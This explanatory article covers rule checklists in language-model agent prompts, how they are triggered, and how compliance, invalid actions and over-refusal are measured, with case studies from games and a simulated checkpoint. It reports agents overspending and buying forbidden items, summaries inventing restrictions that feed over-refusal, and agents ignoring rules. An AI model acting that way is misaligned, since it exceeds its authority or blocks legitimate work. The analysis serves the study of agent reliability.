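# Hand-written rule checklists in the prompts of language-model agents

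## How written rules reach a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a description of a situation and chooses an action, which a program then carries out. Such agents play games, edit software, update customer records and shop online. They also make mistakes that a competent person would not, such as trying to push a rook through their own pawn or spending money without permission. The easiest remedy is to write the missing expertise into the prompt, the text that the model receives. A prompt rule is a plain-language instruction in the prompt about what the agent must or must not do, and a checklist is a set of these rules for the agent to go through before it acts. Some systems show the whole list all the time, while others show a rule only when something in the game or task makes it relevant.

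Developers disagree about how much these checklists help. To understand the disagreement, readers need to know at which point in an agent's working cycle a rule takes effect, and what people measure when they report that it helped.

### One decision cycle

The harness is the program around the model that builds the prompt, reads the model's answer and carries out the action. Game Reasoning Arena is a framework in which language models play board and card games. Its documentation, *Prompting System*, describes one turn of Kuhn Poker, a betting game with three cards. The game software tracks the state of the game, meaning who has which card and who has bet, and turns the part the player may know into text. In this turn, the player holds a Jack, the opponent has checked, the pot holds two chips, and the player can answer 0 to check or 1 to bet. The harness adds a request to reason first and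 then reply in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for the reasoning and one for the action number. A pattern-matching routine called the parser extracts the number from the model's answer, the game applies the move, and the cycle repeats from the new state.

The sample answer in that documentation is a bet based on the false claim that a Jack, the lowest of the three cards, is the highest. The bet is still accepted because betting is legal and the parser searches only for a number.

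The way a harness parses a model's output determines which of the model's mistakes are visible. Kaggle's *Create an LLM Harness*, a developers' guide from a platform that hosts tournaments between models, warns against searching the model's free reasoning for a move when the structured answer is missing. Harnesses that did this mostly picked up options the model had considered and rejected. In one game's archive, 7,477 such substitutions affected 74% of the episodes, so a count of illegal moves there would have been too low.

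### Where a rule can enter

In a hypothetical turn-based strategy game, a player commands workers and soldiers. Workers gather gold, which the player spends on more workers or soldiers. An enemy army starts out of sight and may approach on any turn.

An expert rule about defending the base could go into the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before anything else. *CAST* (2026), a study that trains agents on three games, gives each game a fixed system prompt containing its rules and action format. A defence rule placed there would be present on every turn, including the many turns when no enemy is near. Under Kaggle's guide, developers may use the system prompt to explain a game's mechanics but may not give the model expert tips, such as controlling the centre early, because the tournaments are meant to measure the model's own play.

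Coding agents usually get their rules from a file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the file reaches the model as a user message just after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*. Claude Code does not reread the file from disk on each turn. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably, and it describes the contents as "context, not enforced configuration".

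The harness can also add text on a single turn. In the invented game, a program could watch for a game event, which is a change in the state that the program can detect, such as the enemy coming within a set distance. It could then insert the defence rule only when that event occurs. The condition is the rule's trigger, and showing the rule only while the trigger holds is called conditional activation. Claude Code has a similar feature that lets a developer attach a file pattern to a rule, so that the rule loads only when the agent reads a matching file.

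Finally, a harness can give the model information about the rules after an illegal move. Kaggle's harness repeats the move, states that it "is not a legal move" and asks for another. By default, it calls the model at most twice in total. Google DeepMind's *Game Arena*, a harness for matches between models, can send the same prompt again, add a note that the move was illegal, or explain which rule of the game the move broke. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, an illegal move uses up a step, and by default the model sees only an unchanged board.

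A warning of this kind can be given only after code has refused the move. That refusal is an external check, meaning that code outside the model inspects a proposed action and can block it. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model proposes and a rule admits the proposal, refuses it with a reason, or narrows what the model may propose. A rule in the prompt can affect the action only by influencing the model's answer.

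### A rule shifts probabilities

The difference is easy to write down. Let *s* be the state, *a* an action and *P* the set of rules in the prompt. Then π(*a* | *s*, *P*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s* when its prompt contains *P*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses nearly the same notation, with a fixed model that takes the prompt as one of its inputs. Adding the text description and the parser gives

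$$\pi(a \mid s, P) = \sum_{y \,:\, g(y) = a} q(y \mid d(s), P)$$

where *d*(*s*) is the description of the state, *q* is the model's probability of writing the answer *y*, and *g* is the parser. The sum runs over every answer that the parser would turn into action *a*.

Changing the prompt *P* changes the probabilities of actions but rules none out, since a language model gives some probability, however small, to practically any continuation. If a rule reduces the chance of a forbidden move to 1% per turn, the agent has about a 63% chance of making that move at least once in 100 independent turns. An external check that recognises the move reduces its chance of taking effect to zero. Training against forbidden moves does not fully rule them out either. In *VAM* (2026), a chess study, the best policy gives them exactly zero probability only in the limit where the penalty for them grows without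 bound.

In *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026), two small open models played a newly written strategy game under a prompt stating that a city can train a unit only on an empty tile. When the models answered freely, about 98% of their decisions were malformed or illegal, and attempts to train in an occupied city made up 75% of one model's invalid moves and 43% of the other's. When the harness restricted answers to a numbered list of legal moves, invalid moves disappeared, as they would for any model under that restriction. The models had 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often stronger agents would make such errors.

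Rules in a prompt can change how a model behaves. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) tested revisions of the instruction files that coding agents load for particular kinds of work. Adding a rule raised compliance with it by 37 to 42 percentage points when the model gave one short answer, and deleting a rule lowered compliance. In working contexts of about 15,000 and 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the gain shrank to between 7 and 28 points. *Optimizing the Score* notes that one line can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition may do little.

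### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

An invalid action is one the environment's rules do not allow, such as a bishop jumping over a pawn in chess. The game software detects it immediately.

An unsafe action is one that the environment allows but that causes harm or exceeds what the agent was authorised to do. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that completes its task but buys alcohol against instructions, takes more than one cake and spends over $200. The shop allows all of these purchases, and a check on one purchase at a time can miss the overspending because each item may be within the budget. Wen and colleagues also object to treating every broken policy as a safety failure. In their tests, filters built to catch dangerous content often passed sequences of actions that plainly broke a policy.

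An agent sometimes breaks a rule because it lacks a fact the rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that are correctly formed, approved by the user and seemingly sensible, yet break company policy because the deciding fact never appears in the agent's context. In the notation above, the fact belongs to *s* but is missing from *d*(*s*). Without that fact, the model can't tell how the rule applies, even if the rule is perfectly worded.

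### What to count

The simplest measure is the invalid-action rate:

$$\text{invalid-action rate} = \frac{\text{invalid actions proposed}}{\text{all actions proposed}}$$

The rate of invalid actions varies widely with the game and the model's settings. *AutoHarness* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a model since superseded, chose illegal moves 39.83% of the time in a peg-jumping puzzle, and 22.22% of the time at its high reasoning setting. In the Tower of Hanoi, the rate was zero at both settings. Studies also differ on whether an unreadable answer counts as an invalid action. Lucca pools the two, while *MindTopo* records them separately.

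For a particular rule, the compliance rate is the share of cases in which the rule applied and the agent followed it. Let α be 1 on a step where the rule applies and 0 elsewhere, and let φ be 1 where the agent breaks it:

$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{\sum_t \alpha_t (1 - \varphi_t)}{\sum_t \alpha_t}$$

A rule's compliance rate depends on which turns are counted. Suppose the enemy comes near on five of 100 turns in the invented game, and the agent ignores the defence rule on all five. Its compliance rate is 0%, but dividing by all 100 turns would give 95%. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) counts all steps and acknowledges that a rule that rarely applies then scores high almost automatically. It defends the choice because it compares two driving systems in the same scenarios, where each rule applies about equally often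 to both. This may not hold for game agents, since a rule can change which positions the agent reaches. The rate should therefore be reported with the number of turns on which the rule applied.

High compliance is also compatible with getting little done. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records, 91.2% of 2,640 trials with prohibitions respected all of them, but only 66.8% met the full requirements of the task. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, combine the two demands in one score:

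$$\text{completion under policy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[V_i = 0]$$

Here *C* is 1 if the agent completed task *i*, and *V* is the number of violations during it. The three web agents tested completed an average of 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without a violation. Those agents are long out of date, but *HarmonyGuard* (2025) uses the same product of completion and compliance.

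*V* can include or exclude forbidden actions that the model attempted but the system blocked. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts a forbidden action only if it took effect, and logs rejected requests without counting them. That is reasonable for judging a whole system, but a test of how the written rules affected the model needs a separate count of blocked attempts. Otherwise, the model appears to have followed a rule when an external check stopped it from breaking one.

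The remaining measure is the over-refusal rate, where over-refusal means declining or abandoning legitimate work because of a rule:

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{legitimate tasks declined or abandoned because of a rule}}{\text{all legitimate tasks attempted or declined}}$$

Completion under policy falls when an agent refuses too much or is incompetent, so it cannot identify the cause. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes one way excessive refusal can start. Two small models worked under a prompt containing the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." In summaries written for later use, they sometimes recorded restrictions that nobody had set. The researchers replaced the sentence with one saying that only actions named by the rules or the user's request needed approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to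 0.3%. An invented restriction is not itself a refusal, but it gives an agent that later relies on the summary a reason to refuse.

### What to compare with

All of these numbers need a baseline, and the natural one is the unconstrained agent, meaning the same model in the same harness without the rule set. If the experimenter also switches to a stronger model or allows an extra retry, nobody can tell which change caused the difference in results. Even when only the rules are added, they make the prompt longer, and the added length could also affect the results.

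Testing a rule only against a prompt with no added sentence can badly mislead, as Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* Their agents repaired faulty programs under a token limit that the harness enforced. The agents succeeded in 53.5% of runs with no added sentence and 57.9% with a sentence announcing the limit, an apparent gain of 4.4 points. But a neutral sentence of matched length, which said only that the task was part of a batch of evaluations, raised the success rate by 7.2 points, to 60.7%. The announcement did 2.8 points worse than the neutral sentence, a difference small enough to be chance.

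Hence the case for a third arm. One group of runs gets no added text, one gets the rules, and one gets neutral text of equal length, inserted at the same place and the same moments. For any measure *M*, the effect of the rules' content is then

$$\Delta_{\text{content}} = M(\text{rules}) - M(\text{neutral text})$$

Comparing a rules file with neutral text of similar length can reveal harm from the rules as well as false benefit. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four coding agents with no file, a 278-word rules file and a neutral file of nearly the same length. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of hidden tests with no file, 67.7% with the rules and 100% with the neutral file, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. However, each combination ran only once, and agents vary from run to run. Nabi and colleagues ran each task four times per condition in their main comparison.

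Dhuri's experiment also shows how easily researchers can fail to keep the harness identical across groups. In the part on forbidden network requests, a scripting error meant that agents with no file and agents with the rules file always ran with an external check that blocked such requests, while agents with the neutral file ran without one. Dhuri could still count attempted requests, but could not establish what effect the rules file would have had without the check.

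## The case for putting expert rules in the prompt

The main reason to write expert rules into a prompt is that the model may lack a specialist's knowledge or fail to act on it. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example from a real-time strategy game. Four chatbots answered questions about the game, and Grandmaster-level players graded the answers blind. The models understood the basics reasonably well but struggled with the tech tree (which buildings unlock which units) and with supply limits, which cap army size.

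Those chatbots are outdated, but much stronger models also gain from written expertise. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, which are folders of written procedures for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts or templates. The study ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 professional tasks, with and without human-curated skills. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Natural science gained most (28.8 points) and mathematics least (9.7), which fits the idea that expert text helps most in the areas a model's training covered least.

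When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting, they did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills, so having a model write down what it already knew did not replace the expert's text. But the average gain probably overstates the benefit on an ordinary task, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Some of the folders also contained scripts, so the whole gain can't be attributed to written rules.

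The expert may not have to be human, either. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. On the same benchmark, its agent passed 60.7% of tasks with the improved skills, 56.4% with human-curated ones and 45.5% with none.

### Why text, rather than training or code

Developers can change a prompt faster than they can retrain a model. AlphaStar, the program that beat professional StarCraft II players in 2019, needed about two weeks of training on expert games and then more than a month of learning by trial and error. A tactic written into a prompt takes effect in the next game, and a developer can reuse the same prompt with a new model. A good player who can't program can still read a rule about when to build a second base, notice that the timing is wrong and correct it.

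Finding out whether the correction helped is harder. In *TactiNavi*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that coaches players of a commercial open-world game. When they reran the unchanged system on requests it had answered badly, 38.4% of the new answers were right, so an edit that does nothing can seem to fix more than a third of the failures. The developers had already shipped 15 groups of revisions, and only one passed when the researchers later applied the release checks to them. Another group gained 25.0 points on the requests it was meant to improve but lost 20.8 points on others.

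Some rules are also hard to express except in ordinary language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example "do not share sensitive data". What counts as sensitive depends on the context, and formal policy languages cannot express that dependence. A language model can at least read the rule and make a judgement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the security and safety requirements in three benchmarks and concluded that code could enforce 74% of them. A prompt rule may be the best tool available for the remaining quarter or so. This argument does not apply to the requirements that code can enforce, but the same study sees some use in keeping those in the prompt too, so that the agent picks a permitted action first time instead of running into an error.

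### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has six parts, though many real rules leave some out. The identifier is a short label, such as ROE-02, that developers use to find the rule in a log and count how often the agent broke it. The trigger is the situation where the rule applies, and the action is what the agent must do or avoid. An exception covers cases where the trigger holds but the rule should not apply. The safe alternative is what the agent should do instead of a forbidden action, or when it can't carry out a required one. Without it, the agent has to improvise, and may break a different rule or give up on the task. The priority determines which rule the agent follows when two conflict.

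The trigger and the exception together determine when a rule applies. For a rule *r*, let τ be 1 when its trigger holds in state *s* and ε be 1 when its exception does. Then

$$\alpha_r(s) = \tau_r(s)\,\bigl(1 - \varepsilon_r(s)\bigr)$$

is 1 exactly when the rule binds. This is the same α that appears in the compliance rate, so a rule with a vague trigger or exception has no well-defined compliance rate.

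There is some evidence that spelling out the trigger helps. In the coaching assistant, Liu and colleagues gave each strategy explicit conditions that could be true, false or unknown. For example, one team line-up requires a character who can play a support role. If the player owns none, the assistant suggests another line-up and names the missing role. If the list of characters is missing, it asks the player. With strategies packaged this way, 82.0% of answers were correct, compared with 57.9% with isolated facts. The rate at which the assistant misapplied strategies after the player's situation changed fell from 18.1% to 10.4%. The packages also contain explanations and counterexamples, and code evaluates the conditions, so spelling out the trigger may account for only part of the improvement.

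The "unknown" value matters in games with hidden information, where an agent that sees no enemy near its base may be safe or may have no scouts.

### A checklist for the invented game

Suppose that in the invented strategy game, a worker costs 50 gold, a soldier costs 100, the base can train one unit per turn, and the player sees only the squares near their own units. A short checklist might look like this, with 1 as the highest priority.

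| Rule | Trigger | Required or forbidden action | Exception | Safe alternative | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Gold is below a unit's price | Do not train that unit | None | Train a cheaper unit, or keep gathering | 1 |
| G2 | An enemy soldier is in sight within six squares of the base | Order all soldiers back to the base | Soldiers next to an enemy keep fighting | With no soldiers, train one | 2 |
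| G3 | An enemy soldier is in sight within three squares of a worker | Do not order that worker to gather | Two friendly soldiers stand next to the worker | Move the worker to the base | 3 |
| G4 | The player has fewer than ten soldiers | Do not attack the enemy base | A scout has just seen the base undefended | Keep training soldiers | 4 |
| G5 | No unit has seen the enemy for ten turns | Send one soldier to scout | None | With fewer than two soldiers, train one first | 5 |
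| G6 | There are fewer than eight workers and no enemy is in sight | Train a worker | None | Keep gathering | 6 |

Only G1 concerns an invalid action, which the game would reject anyway. The other five deal with legal moves that a good player would make or avoid. The priorities matter even in a list this short. If the player has one soldier and seven workers and has not seen the enemy for ten turns, G5 calls for a soldier and G6 for a worker. The base can train only one of them, so the agent follows G5, which has higher priority. If the player has only 60 gold, G1 rules out the soldier and the agent trains a worker instead.

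A first draft of G3 might have read, "Be careful with your workers when things get dangerous." This is a bad rule because the agent has to guess what counts as danger and what being careful involves, and nobody could count how often the agent broke it. An agent could also obey it by keeping every worker at home for the whole game, which would leave the player with no gold. The repaired version gives a distance the program can measure, names the forbidden order, makes an exception for guarded workers and tells the agent to send the others somewhere safe. The three-square distance is still a guess that needs testing.

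### Expert tactics in StarCraft II

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) wrote StarCraft II expertise into a prompt, which they published in full in *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model*. Their agent plays in TextStarCraft II, an environment built by Ma and colleagues that describes the state of the game in text and accepts written orders. Scripts place the buildings and aim the weapons, so the model makes only the broader strategic decisions.

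The prompt contains two tactics, each with a name, key buildings, key technologies, key forces, key timing and an applicable situation, which acts as a trigger. The first tactic relies on Zealots and Stalkers, both ground troops, and applies only in the first eight minutes. The second relies on Carriers, large flying warships, and usually applies after six minutes, or earlier if the enemy has air or heavy units. Both tactics therefore apply between the sixth and eighth minutes, and the prompt has no rule for which takes priority. In practice, the model changed tactics between the fourth and sixth minutes.

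After choosing a tactic, the model checks whether the economy urgently needs a new base or gas extractor. For example, it should have two bases once it has more than 16 workers, and it should not build a gas extractor before it has 25. If a building is urgent, the model orders it along with only workers and supply buildings, and leaves the remaining slots empty so that nothing else uses up the money. If not, it orders a mix of technology, economy and military items. Under one rule, the model must not attack until the army and the total population reach set sizes, and must then attack immediately.

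The prompt's instructions end with a list of 72 orders, which Li and colleagues call the legal action library: 19 for training units, 15 for buildings, 26 for research and 12 others, including scouting, retreating and doing nothing. The game searches the model's answer for orders in this format and discards illegal ones. The library should stop the model from inventing orders, but a listed order can still be illegal at a given moment, such as an order to train a Carrier before the necessary buildings exist. The prompt also includes a worked example, whose reasoning mistakenly puts the thresholds for a second and third base at 15 and 35 workers instead of the 16 and 32 given in the rules.

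Li and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-3.5 and compared it with Chain of Summarization, the method Ma and colleagues had published with the environment. That method condenses several observations into a summary and has the model reason from it.

| Built-in opponent | Wins, Chain of Summarization | Wins, Hierarchical Expert Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (level 4) | 21 of 25 | 12 of 12 |
| Harder (level 5) | 7 of 14 | 9 of 12 |
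| VeryHard (level 6) | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Elite (level 7) | No result | 3 of 12 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the VeryHard result, because a split that uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 comparisons if the two methods were equally strong. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) reports that a later agent with added memory won 15% of its games at level 6 with the same model, compared with 8.3% for Chain of Summarization.

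The new prompt added tactics, a fixed order of decisions and a new worked example all at once, and it was about 1,160 tokens longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Li and colleagues therefore also removed one module at a time and played three games per version against the VeryHard opponent. The version without the tactics and the version without the priority checks both lost. The first collected plenty of gas but never built Carriers, even though the order to train them was still in the library. The second had too little gas to build them.

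An agent that wins 75% of its games would lose three in a row only 1.6% of the time, so this is decent evidence that each module mattered. But the sample is small, and the prompt without tactics also had two extra thresholds for building bases, so the missing tactics were not the only difference. The experiment supports expert rules as a way to play better. It leaves their effect on invalid actions open, because win counts don't show how many illegal orders the game discarded.

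### Rules of engagement at a simulated checkpoint

A second rule set is aimed at unsafe actions. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, simulated a military checkpoint with four gates, where a language model directs drones, ground vehicles and robots. They wrote 30 rules. The first ten are rules of engagement:

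| Rule | Priority | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ROE-01 | Critical | No lethal or violent force unless sensors confirm hostile intent |
| ROE-02 | Critical | Identify unknown vehicles and people before escalating |
| ROE-03 | Critical | Try de-escalation before containment or force |
| ROE-04 | High | Keep a distance until identity and intent are clear |
| ROE-05 | Critical | An operator's orders cannot override safety or the rules of engagement |
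| ROE-06 | High | Do not chase anyone beyond the perimeter without authorisation |
| ROE-07 | High | Stay out of restricted zones unless there is a verified threat |
| ROE-08 | High | If non-combatants may be present, only observe and report |
| ROE-09 | Critical | Current sensor data must justify any potentially harmful action |
| ROE-10 | Critical | If intent is unclear, fall back on defensive monitoring |

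Ten workflow rules follow, such as WF-03 (high priority), which requires at least one unit at every gate at all times. The last ten cover what each machine may do. For example, CAP-01 (high) limits drones to observation, and CAP-10 (high) provides a general safe alternative for any action the agent can't carry out safely. Many of the rules contain most of the six parts. ROE-01 has an exception, and ROE-10 pairs a trigger with a fallback.

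The model never sees all 30 rules at once. For each command, a program scores every rule by how closely its text resembles the command and puts the top three into the prompt, along with the position and status of each machine. One component of the score is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

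One of the test commands is "Send all assets to the east gate immediately." The command and WF-03 share three of their 16 distinct words, for a similarity of about 0.19. The command shares no words with ROE-05, the critical rule about operators' orders, so their similarity is zero. The other component, approximate text matching, might still pick up ROE-05, but a rule's priority doesn't affect the ranking. Selecting rules by game events instead of wording would avoid this problem.

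After the model proposes a plan, a judge checks it against the rules and the mission. The judge is the same model with a different prompt, so it may well overlook the same problems the planner does.

Solanki and colleagues gave ten commands to each of four small open models. They used a lenient measure of success, based on the judge's verdict, and a strict one that required every rule to hold and every action to happen as specified. Gemma-2B succeeded on all ten commands by both measures, while LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on eight by the lenient measure and seven by the strict one. Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command in three of the five categories, including the one that tested policy limits. Some models obeyed the order to send units to the east gate but left other gates uncovered, an unsafe action that WF-03 forbids.

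Every run included the rules, so the experiment can't show whether they reduced such failures. It only compares models, and that comparison is less clear on the lenient measure because each model had its own judge.

### Expert strategies in Werewolf

In the five-player version of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, one player is the werewolf and another, the possessed, secretly helps the werewolf. The other three are two ordinary villagers and a seer, who can learn whether a chosen player is the werewolf. The players talk, accuse one another and vote someone out. Expert human villagers sometimes pretend to be the seer to confuse the werewolf's side about who holds which role. Okada and Ito (2025), in *Towards a Strategic Werewolf AI Based on Expert Strategies in Five-Player Werewolf*, built an agent that uses this tactic.

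They encoded the strategies as flowcharts, one for each role on each of the game's two days. A program follows the flowchart to decide whether the agent claims to be the seer, what it claims to have found out and how it votes. ChatGPT then writes the speech. For instance, if a rival also claims to be the seer, the program inserts the rival's name into a prompt that tells the model it is the only real seer and must persuade the others to vote against the impostor. So most of the expertise is in the code, and the prompt contains a decision the program has already made.

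In games against copies of itself, the agent falsely claimed to be the seer while playing a villager, a tactic that Okada and Ito had not seen from earlier agents. They called its results against other agents unsatisfactory because it won too few games. In the contest that Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIWolfDial 2025*, it won 36 of 77 games (46.8%) and came fifth of eight. The top agent won 67.1%. The teams used different models and the organisers could not run every combination of teams and roles, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the strategies. Okada and Ito didn't run a version of the agent without the strategies, and they list the lack of any such measurement among the project's shortcomings.

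They attribute the low win rate largely to rigid rules. A human expert would change approach when other players grew suspicious, but the agent had no reliable way to detect suspicion and often kept repeating its claims.

Rules this closely fitted to one game are also unlikely to help in another. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, offers developers a template called GuidedLLM, whose prompt contains hand-written rules and strategy for a specific game. According to its documentation, the template is for educational use only and "it won't generalize to other games". Comparing GuidedLLM with ARC Prize's basic template at their default settings wouldn't measure the value of the rules even on that one game, because GuidedLLM runs on o3 with high reasoning effort and the basic template runs on the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

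## The case for showing a rule only when a game event calls for it

An agent with a whole checklist in its prompt has two jobs on every turn. It has to notice which triggers hold, and it has to do what the matching rules require. If the agent never follows a rule by accident, the rule's compliance rate is the product of two probabilities:

$$\text{compliance rate} = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{noticed})$$

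Supporters of conditional activation want a program to detect when a rule applies. Code can easily compare a distance with a threshold, while a model that is planning its economy can overlook a critical number.

Models overlook instructions that are still in the prompt. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models forgot formatting instructions while working on demanding tasks, and a reminder just before the answer helped. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether models act on an earlier constraint when a later situation, the trigger, calls for it. Models did notably worse when the trigger arrived together with a distracting task. Strong reasoning models caught more triggers, but they could start giving reminders all the time.

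*How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*, from the makers of the agent toolkit Strands Agents, describes a test in which the same thing happened to an agent that renews library books. Its short instructions included the rule that recalled books cannot be renewed. In 43% of the 105 failed runs, the agent renewed a book without checking its status. In 40%, it did not send a confirmation afterwards.

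A model that sees every rule may act on one whose trigger is false, for instance by pulling its soldiers home when no enemy is near. Irrelevant rules also take up space. If an expert writes 30 rules of 40 tokens each, the model reads 120,000 tokens of rules over a 100-turn game, compared with 12,000 if the harness shows only the three that apply on an average turn. (Many providers charge less for text that repeats at the start of every prompt, so the saving in money is smaller.) Longer lists can also hurt play. In *Skill Adapter* (2026), success rates fell for every method as the pool of written skills grew from 50 to 1,000.

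### Triggers that a program checks

To activate rules by code, the harness tracks a few state variables, such as the player's gold and the distance from the base to the nearest visible enemy. Each rule has a predicate, which is a true-or-false test on those variables. The harness evaluates every predicate on every turn and inserts the rules whose predicates are true into the prompt.

Let *ŝ* be the program's record of the state, *R* the full set of rules and *P*₀ the fixed part of the prompt. With α again equal to 1 when a rule's trigger holds and its exception does not, the prompt at turn *t* is

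$$P_t = P_0 \cup \{\, r \in R : \alpha_r(\hat{s}_t) = 1 \,\}$$

The hat on *ŝ* is there because the program's record can differ from the true state.

*RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) keeps such a record for ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. It tracks where the agent is, what it is holding, which containers are open and where it last saw each object. A program updates the record by matching patterns in the game's replies, without calling a model. The harness then inserts general rules, rules about how the game's actions work, and the procedure for the current type of task. Only the procedure varies, and it changes only with the type of task, so a heating task gets its heating rules at every step. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rules alone added 14.9 percentage points to a success rate of 35.8%. But the baseline had no rules, so the gain doesn't show whether selecting them helped.

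*State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) proposes the same division of labour for agents that talk to users, with explicit rules computing a decision from the live state and the harness passing the result to the model. The rules always give the same output for the same input, but a language model that interprets the input first may not.

Developers also have to choose where to insert an active rule. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with eight event detectors that examine the conversation after each step. Its designers added them because the agent followed standing instructions, such as always running tests after an edit, less reliably over long sessions. Reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, instead add newly triggered rules to the system prompt between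 an agent's actions. They advise developers to retest this choice with each new generation of models.

### Eight turns of the invented game

The six-rule checklist for the invented strategy game needs only a short program:

```
every turn:
    s = update_record(s, observation)
    for r in rules:
        if not r.on and r.start(s):
            r.on = true
            r.told = false
        else if r.on and r.stop(s):
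            r.on = false
    due = rules where r.on and not r.exception(s)
          and not (r.once and r.told)
    shown = first 3 of due, in order of priority
    for r in shown: r.told = true
    prompt = fixed_text + describe(observation) + text_of(shown)
```

Suppose each gathering worker brings in 10 gold per turn. The player starts with six workers and three soldiers, and no unit has seen the enemy for nine turns. The table shows the state at the start of each turn, assuming the agent follows the rules it sees and otherwise trains soldiers when it can afford them. Distances are in squares.

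| Turn | Gold | Workers | Soldiers | Turns since last sighting | Enemy to base | Enemy to nearest worker | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 6 | 3 | 9 | Not seen | Not seen | G4, G6 |
| 2 | 130 | 7 | 3 | 10 | Not seen | Not seen | G4, G5, G6 |
| 3 | 150 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 | G4 |
| 4 | 130 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 5 | G2, G4 |
| 5 | 110 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 | G2, G4 |
| 6 | 90 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 | G1, G2, G3 |
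| 7 | 160 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 5 | G2, G4 |
| 8 | 130 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6 | G4 |

On turn 2, the count of quiet turns reaches ten, so the program shows G5, the rule to send a scout. It should show the rule only once, when the count reaches ten. If it repeated G5 on every quiet turn, an agent that followed the rule each time might send out one soldier after another until nobody was left to defend the base. The program therefore marks G5 as told and shows it again only after a new sighting and another ten quiet turns. If higher-priority rules had left no room for G5 in the prompt on turn 2, it would have stayed due on turn 3.

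Rule G2, which calls the soldiers home, has to stay in the prompt for as long as the danger lasts. It is added when the enemy comes within six squares of the base and removed only when the enemy is more than eight squares away. With a single threshold of six, it would have been added on turn 4, removed on turn 5, added again on turn 6 and removed again on turn 7, and the soldiers might have spent those turns marching back and forth.

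Four rules are due on turn 6, because the player can't afford a soldier and the enemy has come within three squares of a worker. The program shows at most three, so it leaves out G4, the ban on attacking the enemy base with fewer than ten soldiers. That does no harm here, since G2 is keeping the soldiers at home. In another position the limit could hide a ban when the agent needs it, so a designer might exempt critical rules from the limit.

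*SkillCycle* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, a program that selects guidance for household and shopping agents. The router discards guidance whose preconditions it can't confirm from the agent's observations, then ranks the rest first by priority and then by how specific the conditions are. If two critical items still tie, it shows neither. It also withholds guidance it has already given until it can confirm that the agent has made progress.

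Over the eight turns, the program inserts a rule 16 times, compared with 48 for a prompt that always contains all six. Seven of the 16 insertions are G4, because the player has fewer than ten soldiers throughout. A better trigger for G4 would be the agent's intention to attack, but the program can't determine that from the board. The handlers that Strands Agents tested instead inspect the action the model has proposed. If the action breaks a rule, the handler cancels it and sends the model a correction, so the handler serves as an external check as well as a reminder.

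### Missed, late and stale triggers

The main risk of conditional activation is that the harness wrongly leaves out a rule, and the model then has no chance to detect the trigger itself.

If the enemy approaches from a side where the player has no units, its distance is unknown, and a program that treats "unknown" as "no enemy" never shows G2. The program can also remove G2 too early. If only the scout can see the enemy, and the model follows G2 and calls the scout home with the other soldiers, the enemy drops out of view and the program removes the rule while the danger is still there. A model with the full list and a memory of the previous turn could work out that the enemy hadn't gone far.

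A trigger can also come too late. If the enemy covers three squares per turn, it crosses six squares in two turns, and soldiers who are four turns from home arrive after the damage. The distance at which G2 comes on should satisfy

$$d_{\text{on}} \ge v_{\text{enemy}} \times T_{\text{return}}$$

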